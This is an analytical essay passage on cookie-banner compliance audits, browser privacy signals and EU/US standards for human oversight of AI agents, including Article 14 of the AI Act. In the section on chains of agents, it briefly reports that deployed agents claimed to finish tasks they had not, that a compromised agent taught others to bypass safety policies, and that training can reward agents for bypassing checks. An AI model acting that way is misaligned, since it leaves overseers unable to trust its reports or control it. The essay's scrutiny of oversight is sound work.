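In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and analysed 680 that used a banner from one of five large suppliers. Only 80 of these sites (11.8%) met all three conditions. Half of the 680 had no button for rejecting everything, and just 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. More than half ticked optional boxes in advance. Nearly a third inferred consent from actions such as scrolling or visiting the site. Four of the five suppliers had at least one customer whose banner met the conditions, so their software could evidently produce such a banner.

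For the far larger 2025 audit, Nouwens and colleagues examined 254,148 websites in 31 countries and found banners on 67% of them. Of those banners, 15% were minimally compliant. Little seems to have changed since 2019, but the newer test was stricter because it also required the two buttons to be about equally visible and visitors to be able to choose individual purposes. The share of UK banners that let people refuse on the first screen rose from 12.6% in 2019 to 42%. Part of that rise may come from the wider range of suppliers in the later audit, but it is too large to dismiss.

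In a more recent British audit, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) loaded 2,061 websites in May 2026 and found 1,058 banners. A third of the banners offered no direct way to refuse, and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting. Clarke and Mehrnezhad also count the 49% of sites with no banner as violations, which seems too harsh, because a site that uses only essential cookies doesn't need one.

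They then ran a screen reader on each site. It could read 95% of the banners, but it announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded, and only 42% had descriptive button labels. A blind visitor could therefore miss the banner or not know what a button does. Banners that broke privacy rules also tended to be the least accessible, which fits WebAIM's suggestion that companies' privacy and accessibility practices are related.

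As reject buttons have become more common, some websites have found other ways to discourage refusal. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, built a tool that detects nine newer tactics and ran it on 14,000 websites. Some charge people who refuse tracking, such as the German magazine site Hörzu, which asked for €4. Others make it hard to withdraw consent later, and these sites set 25% more cookies on average. An audit that looked only for a reject button would miss both tactics.

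### Choices that websites ignore

A fair banner is of little use if the website ignores the visitor's choice. Matte and colleagues checked whether websites respected these choices by reading the consent string. Of 1,426 European websites that used the industry framework, 141 (10%) recorded consent before the visitor chose anything. The researchers then refused consent on 560 sites, and 27 (5%) recorded full acceptance anyway.

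False records of consent could also spread, because the framework let suppliers store a user's answer in a shared cookie that other websites could read. Twenty sites recorded consent in that cookie after the researchers had refused it, so other sites could have relied on a false record.

Other audits found much higher failure rates by examining the tracking itself. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, used machine learning to operate banners and classify cookies on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably kept collecting data for analytics or advertising after a refusal. The gap between 5% and 65% can arise because a banner may record a refusal correctly while other code on the same page sets advertising cookies without checking that record.

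Popular websites were more likely to offer a reject button, but also more likely to ignore users' clicks on it. This is a clear case of superficial compliance. A journalist or a rival can easily see the button, but needs special software to find out what it does.

Refusing still prevents a large increase in tracking, though it doesn't stop the tracking already under way. Clarke and Mehrnezhad counted an average of 43.4 requests to trackers before the visitor answered, 44.5 after refusal and 218.5 after acceptance. Some of the remaining requests may be lawful, because Britain has exempted certain low-risk analytics cookies from the consent rule since February 2026.

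### Clicking without reading

Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent banners into their everyday browsing and collected 1,280 answers. In 93% of cases, participants never went beyond the first screen, and they consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 answers (1.3%). Removing the reject button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

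Nobody could reasonably be expected to read all of a cookie banner's disclosures. In the 2019 audit, websites that named the companies receiving data listed a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, which would take about half an hour to read before viewing the page. Users of coding agents face similar pressure to approve commands without reading them, though each prompt is much shorter.

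Better design may not help people who have stopped paying attention. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, showed 228 people a series of banners, some designed to steer them towards accepting. Most participants agreed to every request whatever the design. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 22-point effect, because a misleading design has little effect on people who would have accepted anyway. But it suggests that habit can influence people's choices at least as much as layout.

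### What made websites add a reject button

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best before-and-after evidence. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Of the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout, 73 (2.9%) let visitors either accept or refuse cookies at the start, and 760 (30.7%) did so at the end.

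Much of the change in France followed a single enforcement action. On 31 December 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google and Facebook because their websites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Singh and colleagues put the penalties at $170 million for Google and $68 million for Facebook. Dimova and colleagues found 16% more compliant French websites in March 2022 and a further 22% by September. Google announced in April that it would redesign its banner, and did so across the EU. Neither CNIL's January 2020 guidance nor the end of its grace period in March 2021 had produced a comparable jump.

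Fines against two famous companies seem to have persuaded many others to add reject buttons, but the French figures come from only 81 websites. Reject buttons were also spreading elsewhere in Europe in 2022, and one of the study's authors works at CNIL. Still, the timing is hard to explain without the fines.

Direct complaints seem to work too. In May 2021, the privacy campaign group noyb targeted 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, and by August 42% had fixed the problems. Britain's accessibility inspectors had similar success with letters that listed specific faults and gave a deadline.

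The 2025 audit by Nouwens and colleagues found much weaker effects. Compliance was only 2.8 percentage points higher in countries whose regulators had issued guidance, and a history of fines made no detectable difference. But comparing countries is a poor way to measure the effect of fines, because a French penalty that changes Google's banner throughout the EU also raises compliance in countries that have never fined anyone. Nouwens and colleagues warn that records of fines are incomplete and that their result does not prove fines ineffective.

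The choice of banner supplier explained far more, about 18% of the variation between websites.

| Supplier | Banners that were minimally compliant |
|---|---|
| Shopify | 65% |
| OneTrust | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 17% |
| CookieYes | 8% |
| Osano | 4% |

Dimova and colleagues doubt that banner suppliers caused much of the improvement over time. Reject buttons also spread on websites that built their own banners, and suppliers did not move all their customers to fair designs after the French sanctions. A company that wants to obey the law may also choose a supplier whose templates make that easy, in which case the effect of the company's decision could be mistaken for the supplier's influence.

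This explanation is less convincing for Shopify. Merchants choose Shopify to run a shop and get the banner with it, so its high score more likely reflects the software's defaults. If so, it is some of the better evidence that a platform can spread a fair design to people who never looked for one. Suppliers of standalone banners have a different incentive, because their customers often want visitors to accept cookies. A supplier that insisted on a prominent reject button could lose business, much as an honest overlay seller could.

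### The Belgian case against the framework

CNIL sanctioned individual companies over their banners, while Belgium's data protection authority examined the industry framework because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. In February 2022, the authority found that the framework broke the GDPR, fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to correct the problems.

IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only published a standard. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a consent string can be personal data, because a company can link it to a particular visitor. It also ruled that IAB Europe could share legal responsibility for consent strings, because it influenced how members handled them. In May 2025, a Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine. The court found IAB Europe jointly responsible for the consent strings, but not for everything advertisers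 later did with people's data.

The fine was small, but the ruling means that a standards body can be liable for the system it designs. That gives it a reason to check whether members follow the rules. It could also encourage the body to publish only loose recommendations and monitor nobody, since having less influence over its members may reduce its liability.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

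Browsers can let people set their privacy preferences once instead of on every site. An early attempt, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, relied on websites to publish their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft supported it in Internet Explorer, but it never spread widely. Nouwens and colleagues attribute this partly to its complexity for website owners and partly to the lack of any political pressure on browser makers.

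Firefox introduced Do Not Track, a simple privacy signal, in 2011, and other major browsers followed. When a user turned it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent to a website. No law required websites to honor the signal, and most ignored it. California required them only to disclose how they responded. Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertising companies argued that a default did not express a user's choice. W3C, which had been trying to agree on a standard response, closed its working group in January 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

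Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, uses almost the same technology. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. The main difference is that California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to treat the signal as a demand to stop selling or sharing the user's data. These businesses may still pass data to contractors that use it only on their behalf. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have similar rules.

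State officials have enforced requirements to honour browser privacy signals. In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after California's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had ignored such a signal. In September 2025, the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included failing to honour the signals. That month, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that appeared to disregard them.

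The most recent audit suggests that about half of the websites that can be checked respond to the signal. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025 and read two codes that the advertising industry uses to pass on Americans' choices. The older code has four characters, such as "1YYN", and the third shows whether the user has opted out.

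With Global Privacy Control on, 610 of the 1,310 websites that used the older code (46.6%) changed it to show an opt-out. Of the 1,092 that used its replacement, 515 (47.2%) did the same. An earlier study found that only 15% of websites using the replacement did so in April 2024, so compliance may have risen quickly, although differences between the two studies could account for some of the increase. Only about a fifth of the websites used either code, and compliance at the rest can't be measured from the codes.

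Fifty percent compliance with Global Privacy Control is poor for a legal duty, but Do Not Track never came close to it. The two signals also differ in ways besides legal force. Global Privacy Control covers only the sale and sharing of data, and it arrived when companies were already building privacy tools for other laws. Still, it is hard to find a better comparison of the same design with and without legal force.

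Many recorded opt-outs never reached advertisers. Aziz and Wilson found that websites never sent either code to 82.7% of the advertisers in their data. They also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit. After the researchers opted out, using the browser signal or one of two other methods, 57% to 64% of websites loaded fewer pixels, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely. Aziz and Wilson can't say how many of the remaining cases were illegal, because the contracts that allow some companies to keep receiving data are private.

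Users, too, usually cannot tell whether a website has obeyed the signal. A few sites confirm it. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) records that Ars Technica displayed the message "Global Privacy Control Applied". Regulators can check by sending the signal to thousands of websites and comparing the traffic with and without it, as the researchers did.

### Whether better banners would protect anyone

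Even if regulators put an equally prominent reject button on every banner, most visitors might never press it. *Senseful Consense* (2026) describes a 2023 company study of a banner that let people accept everything, refuse everything, close the banner or open detailed settings. It found that 25.4% of visitors accepted, 5.3% refused, 0.4% opened the settings and 68% ignored or closed the banner.

These figures support the objection that the button does little, but they also suggest where enforcement could help more. Silence is not consent under the GDPR, so a website that obeyed the law would not track visitors who ignored its banner. In this study, visitors who ignored or closed the banner outnumbered those who refused by about thirteen to one. Yet Bouhoula and colleagues found that 73.4% of websites probably collected data from visitors who hadn't touched the banner. Requiring websites to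 collect nothing until a visitor agrees would protect far more people than a reject button, if regulators could enforce it.

Websites that want more consent could respond by asking for it in a box that blocks the page. In the browser-extension experiment, participants were nearly four times as likely to ignore a strip across the page as a box that blocked it. Visitors in a hurry may press whichever button removes the box.

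AWS likewise treats silence as a refusal when it advises blocking an agent's action if nobody responds. But an agent, unlike a news site, often can't finish its job without the permission it requests, so its user has a much stronger reason to click "allow".

### Moving consent into the browser

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a way to avoid repeated banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One provision, Article 88b, would have given legal force to privacy choices that people make in their browser. Dimova and colleagues support the idea because a common technical signal would reduce the differences between banners and make websites easier to inspect.

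National governments removed the article from their draft on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the decision to intensive lobbying and names Germany and Google as opponents of the article. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* describes the decision more mildly, as a wish to postpone the measure. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers to restore the article.

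EU governments agreed on their full negotiating position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that it aims for fewer cookie banners but places no duty on browsers. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). From 1 January 2027, by contrast, a California law will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

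A European signal would have to carry more information than California's. One digit is enough to refuse everything, but EU law requires consent to be specific, so the signal would have to let a person allow analytics on one site and refuse advertising everywhere. The 19 groups want signals to be binding for each company and each purpose. People rarely open a banner's settings, so few are likely to configure that much detail, and the choice the browser offers first would probably decide the outcome for most of them.

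## Official standards for human oversight in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight, and European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-3, to turn that duty into product requirements. The EU is trying to settle these details earlier than it did under the GDPR, which defined consent in general terms and left regulators and courts to spend years working out what a cookie banner has to look like. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Its standards agency is working on voluntary standards for AI agents, which could gain some force through liability law.

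### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that this classification depends on a system's purpose, regardless of its technology. The high-risk category covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The same agent software can therefore be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it summarises meeting notes.

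Coding assistants usually fall outside both routes. An agent that managed a power grid would probably be high-risk, but one that maintains a car rental firm's database is not. The AI Act still requires the makers of such agents to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the Cyber Resilience Act can require them to protect the agents against attackers. But Nannini and colleagues find that no EU law requires makers to ensure, before sale, that an ordinary software agent will not harm people in normal operation.

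Makers of general-purpose agents can't always predict which rules will apply. They can prohibit high-risk uses in the contract and block them in the software, or design for the strictest rules they can foresee. An employer that turns a general assistant into a CV screener may become the system's provider in law and take on the provider's duties.

For high-risk systems, the provider must include interface tools that let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

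- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build an oversight measure into the product or specify one to be carried out by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that providers therefore have duties of design and information, while deployers have operational ones. An employer using a system, for example, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric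 data. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not require approval before every action. Nannini and colleagues interpret the words "appropriate and proportionate" to mean that whether an action needs approval depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. A provider who can show that an action is low-risk or easy to undo may let the agent proceed without approval.

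None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### Presumption of conformity

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a system complying with it also meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the system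 breaks the law.

Following the standard is voluntary. A provider could instead design its own controls and explain in its technical documentation how they satisfy Article 14. But it would then have no presumption of conformity to protect it if a regulator challenged the explanation, and it would have to argue about what "effectively" means. Small firms in particular are likely to choose the standard for this reason.

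A product can gain the presumption without any outside inspection. For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider carries out its own assessment, with or without a harmonised standard. US agencies already complain about unreliable self-assessments in suppliers' accessibility reports. An AI provider could make the same mistakes, and they might go unnoticed until a market regulator tested the system.

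Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its compliance work, so a company that follows it gains no presumption that its stop button works.

### The draft oversight standard

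In early 2026, a single draft standard covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the committee had split it into three parts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's government. The third part, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In a 21 October update, European Parliament Research still described every requested standard except the one on quality management as under development. DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free, which shows the topics covered but not how strict the requirements are.

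An AI recruitment agent is a good test of those topics because it is clearly high-risk. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. The agent reads the CVs, ranks the applicants, invites the top 40 to interview and rejects the other 360 by email. One recruiter oversees the agent.

The draft starts by identifying risk scenarios. The agent might mark down people who took time off to raise children, or misread a foreign qualification. It might also send a rejection to someone the recruiter had already promised an interview.

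The next heading, "reaction timeframe", presumably refers to the time a person has to act before harm occurs. The recruiter has no time if the agent emails each rejection as soon as it scores the CV, but has a day if the agent holds the emails until the following afternoon. The provider can therefore build in reaction time, as Railway did when it delayed deletions by 48 hours.

Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. This makes sense for a system that has to balance a power grid in milliseconds, but a recruitment agent does not have to reject people instantly. A provider might still argue that a person could not keep up with the agent. The standard would need to distinguish tasks that have to be done quickly from products that the provider chose to make fast, but the contents list does not show whether it does.

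The next heading, "Overload and conflict", is promising because it could require the provider to work out the reviewer's workload before choosing a control. The recruiter would need 12 hours to read 360 rejected applications for two minutes each. With only an hour, the recruiter has 10 seconds for each, which is too short to assess a career, but an employer could still truthfully report that a person reviews every rejection.

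The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review:** The recruiter checks a sample of rejections every month. This could reveal that the agent marks down parents, but the people it wrongly rejected may have taken other jobs by then.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** The agent asks the recruiter to look at applicants who score close to the cut-off. This uses the recruiter's time well, but it would miss an excellent applicant whom the agent confidently ranked last.
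- **Continuous monitoring:** The recruiter watches the ranking as it develops. This could catch a sudden fault, such as the agent giving everyone the same score, but a person is unlikely to watch attentively for long.

A sensible product would combine them. It could hold all rejections for a day and alert the recruiter to borderline applicants and a random sample of the rest, so that the recruiter also sees some of the agent's confident decisions.

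Some measures depend on the employer. The provider can recommend that a trained recruiter spend half a day on each vacancy, but it can't make the employer pay for that time. The draft has headings on the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and on "limitations on residual risk". The second section presumably limits how much risk a provider may leave to its customers. Without such a limit, a provider could sell an agent with few controls and tell customers in the manual to supervise it carefully.

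### Testing people and controls

The draft has a heading for automation bias testing, which is the closest any of these standards comes to checking whether oversight is effective. Neither WCAG nor MCP requires anything similar. In such a test, a provider could hide 20 well-qualified applicants among the agent's rejections and count how many the recruiter reinstates. If the recruiter reinstated three, the provider would know that the review screen wasn't working, however clearly it displayed the agent's reasons.

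A useful requirement would specify who takes part in the test, how long they work, how many planted errors they must catch and what happens if they miss too many. Without these details, a provider could test its own specialists on a quiet morning, even though the real reviewers will be busy human resources staff, or release the product regardless of the result. DIN's contents list suggests that the draft is less detailed than this, because its two headings on automation bias share one page with the next topic.

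The draft also covers four functions for intervening. Article 14 mentions them all, and the recruitment agent shows how they differ.

| Function | What the recruiter does | A possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the ranking and reads the CVs | There may be no time to do the work by hand |
| Override | Moves a rejected applicant to the interview list | The agent may restore its own ranking when it next updates the list |
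| Reverse | Cancels a rejection | This works while the email is waiting, but not after the applicant has read it |
| Move to a safe state | Stops the agent halfway through its emails | Some applicants have an answer and others do not |

In the last case, a safe state might mean the agent sends nothing more, keeps the interviews already booked and lists everyone it has contacted. Simply ending the program could leave the recruiter unsure who had received a rejection. An inspector could test this in a few minutes by pressing stop while the agent is sending a batch of dummy emails.

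These functions are far easier to inspect than the quality of a recruiter's judgement. If the final standard defines them precisely, a buyer could also require them by contract, even for a coding agent that Article 14 doesn't cover.

The most detailed control in the draft's contents list is for remote biometric identification. Its headings include technical prevention of unreviewed results and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. "Technical prevention" suggests software that withholds a match until people have reviewed it, which would be a true approval step. The draft can be this specific because the law requires two people to confirm a match. For other uses, the law leaves the choice of control to a risk assessment, and the standard probably will too.

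### Chains of agents

Oversight is harder when the recruiter never sees most of the work. Suppose one agent extracts each applicant's details, a second searches for public information, a third scores the applicant and a fourth writes the email. With 400 applicants, these agents produce 1,600 pieces of work, but the recruiter sees only the final list.

Suppose the first agent drops the page of a CV that lists a foreign medical degree. The third agent gives the applicant a low score, which is reasonable given what it received, and the recruiter's screen correctly shows that the agent found no degree. The recruiter therefore has no reason to press the override button, even though it works.

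Nannini and colleagues argue that people can't rely on instructions or on the agents' own accounts to prevent such failures. They cite tests of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. One compromised agent also taught others to bypass safety policies. Developers may also unintentionally train agents to avoid oversight, for example by rewarding a model for finishing a task after it bypassed an automated check.

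Their solution is to put the controls outside the model. An agent that only summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but has no function for sending or deleting them. Such limits would have helped PocketOS more than an approval prompt, since its agent's token had none. Controls of this kind fall mainly under a separate draft standard on cybersecurity.

For actions that do need a person, Nannini and colleagues propose that software track which steps depend on one another. If the recruiter has to approve one applicant's rejection, the system would pause that email and anything that relies on it, but carry on with the other applicants. It would also set the level of oversight for each action as it comes up, so a score close to the cut-off would get more attention than a clear one. This could prevent long waits, which tempt companies to remove approval steps. But they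 acknowledge that no existing system sets oversight action by action, and someone would still have to write the rules for which of the 1,600 pieces of work a person sees.

Under the draft standard, a provider could place alerts between the agents, compare each extracted record with the original CV and have a person review samples from every stage. But the contents list has no heading that mentions agents or chains, though it has a whole part on biometric identification. A provider may therefore monitor the intermediate steps only if its own risk assessment identifies them as dangerous. A provider that checks only the final list could miss the dropped page and still believe it had followed the standard.

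Responsibility is also complicated when several companies supply the agents. The provider of the complete high-risk system must ensure that the whole chain complies, and its suppliers must help. But the provider may know little about how a supplier's agent works, and that agent may change after the provider has tested the chain.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace, because nobody could tell whether it still matched the system the provider assessed. They published this in April 2026, before the EU postponed the requirements to December 2027, so it is now best understood as a warning about what will apply then. This strict interpretation is reasonable, but regulators have yet to test it, and providers would probably argue that they can detect drift well enough.

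StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page about the oversight draft, lists Enrico Panai, one of the paper's authors, as a convenor, so the paper's view of the standards comes partly from someone who helps to write them. Such people know the standards well, but may also be inclined to think that standards can solve the problem. Even so, the paper quotes a harsher assessment from The Future Society, a policy organisation, which expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

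### Who writes the standards

More than 1,000 experts have contributed to the European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the process. The group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes of committee meetings.

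The complaint rests partly on a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The campaigners argue that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and assess the results. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. But the Commission described standard-setting as a private activity and said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

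This makes the claim of industry dominance hard to confirm or refute. Counting the experts wouldn't settle it either, because large companies can pay staff to attend every meeting, while a disability charity or trade union may send one person to a few. CEN and CENELEC say the committee has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including consumer and other public-interest groups, but wide participation doesn't show who wrote the text.

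The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since taken up part of the campaigners' case. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to seek more openness in the drafting of EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Cost is another barrier. The German edition of the oversight draft starts at €105.20, which is trivial for a software company but may deter a curious programmer or a volunteer group. In Britain, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* lets visitors read the draft and comment online, and it recorded four comments. CEN (2025) reports that 31 national standards bodies, or 91.2%, have online platforms for comments. The public can therefore often comment on drafts, but may have to pay for the final text.

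WCAG, by contrast, is free to read. That helped WebAIM and others build tools that check websites against it, and it lets a blind customer look up the exact rule a shop has broken. A job applicant rejected by an AI agent would find it harder to challenge an employer over a standard that costs €100 to read.

The standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. The second has passed too, whether it was August 2025, as European Parliament Research reports, or August 2026, as stated in a presentation published by the Council of the EU.

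In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the organisations can publish it without the usual final vote and address comments from the enquiry in the next version. The announcement does not name the six drafts. If the oversight standard is among them, a criticism made in September 2026 that it neglects chains of agents might not be addressed until the second edition.

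Several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Their concern is reasonable, because a presumption of conformity gives the first edition legal effect even if everyone expects to revise it. But more delay would also cause problems, because without a standard, providers would have to guess what Article 14 requires or lobby for another postponement.

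The public enquiry on the quality management standard ended in January 2026, and the Commission cited the standard about nine months later. If the oversight standard moves at roughly the same pace, the Commission would cite it around July 2027, about five months before the rules for recruitment agents take effect. Providers can start from the draft, but those who wait for the final version will have little time to redesign and test a product.

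### International guidance and the NIST initiative

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing their own document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes its scope as guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems for all types of organisation. The draft went to a vote in November 2025, and the German comment period ended in February 2026. In July, Portail Qualité still listed it under development.

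ISO/IEC 42105 is only guidance, so a product can't fail it. Even when finished, it would create no presumption of conformity with Article 14, because only standards cited in the Official Journal do that. Its advantage is that a company in Japan or Brazil could use it without adopting European law, and a buyer anywhere could turn parts of it into contract terms.

The draft also seems poorly suited to chains of agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a self-contained system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That assumption fits a recruiter reading a ranked list, but not four agents exchanging information before the list appears.

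In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its goals are that people can adopt agents with confidence and that agents act securely on their users' behalf and work with other software. NIST standards are generally voluntary for private companies, although agencies and business customers often write them into contracts.

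The early work concentrated on security. A month before the launch, NIST asked the public for information, with a deadline of 9 March. Nannini and colleagues list topics including hidden instructions that hijack an agent, corrupted training data, agents that exploit loopholes in their goals, and governance controls. The request also covered how to establish an agent's identity, but it set no requirements for products.

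None of these topics is an oversight interface, though "governance controls" could include one. Work on identity could help people oversee agents indirectly. If each agent had its own credentials, a log could show which agent deleted a file and on whose behalf, and an administrator could cut off that agent without stopping the rest. But a standard could support all of this without requiring an agent to wait for a person's approval. Work on interoperability is even less likely to produce approval steps, as MCP shows.

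### How liability could give standards force

Liability could give companies a reason to follow a voluntary standard. After an accident, a company might find it easier to defend itself in court if it had used a well-known safeguard than if it had ignored one.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a missing stop function in a high-risk product could trigger this presumption. A provider that followed the harmonised standard would have good evidence that it met the requirement, though it could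 still be liable if the product was unsafe in some other way.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not companies for the loss of business data. It also wouldn't help an applicant whose only loss was a job interview, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses on their own. Both would have to rely on other laws or a contract. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025.

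US negligence law usually tests whether a company took reasonable care. Following a published standard is evidence of reasonable care but is rarely conclusive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm. Most other tugs at the time had no working radios either, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safety device.

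The makers of the 32 popular MCP hosts that had no approval step by default might therefore be unable to defend themselves by showing that the others lacked one too. A plaintiff could argue that the protocol had recommended a human in the loop since 2024 and that competitors had already built approval steps. But many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and software contracts often limit what customers can recover, so the threat of liability is strongest when an agent injures someone or damages property.

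Some states offer companies a legal defence, often called a safe harbour, if they follow a recognised framework. Ohio has done this for data breaches since 2018. A business whose written security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's can use that programme as a defence against certain claims that poor security caused a breach. Safe harbours reward companies for preparing before an accident without forcing them to follow a framework.

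Texas included a narrower defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability under that law if it substantially complies with NIST's AI risk management framework or a similar one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which mainly targets intentional misuse of AI. The defence therefore gives an ordinary software company little reason to add an approval step, and it wouldn't block a customer's negligence claim.

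A safe harbour for agents would also need a more specific standard than the NIST framework, which covers how an organisation manages risk. A company could document its risks, appoint a committee and still ship an agent that deletes files without asking. Responsible Care had a similar weakness. A state could instead protect companies only if an independent tester had confirmed that their agents stop before specified actions under default settings.

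Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging less for agents that pass such tests. According to Nannini and colleagues, many traditional insurers have so far excluded AI from their policies. They struggle to price a product whose risks can change faster than their models, so they would probably want the tests repeated after every major update.
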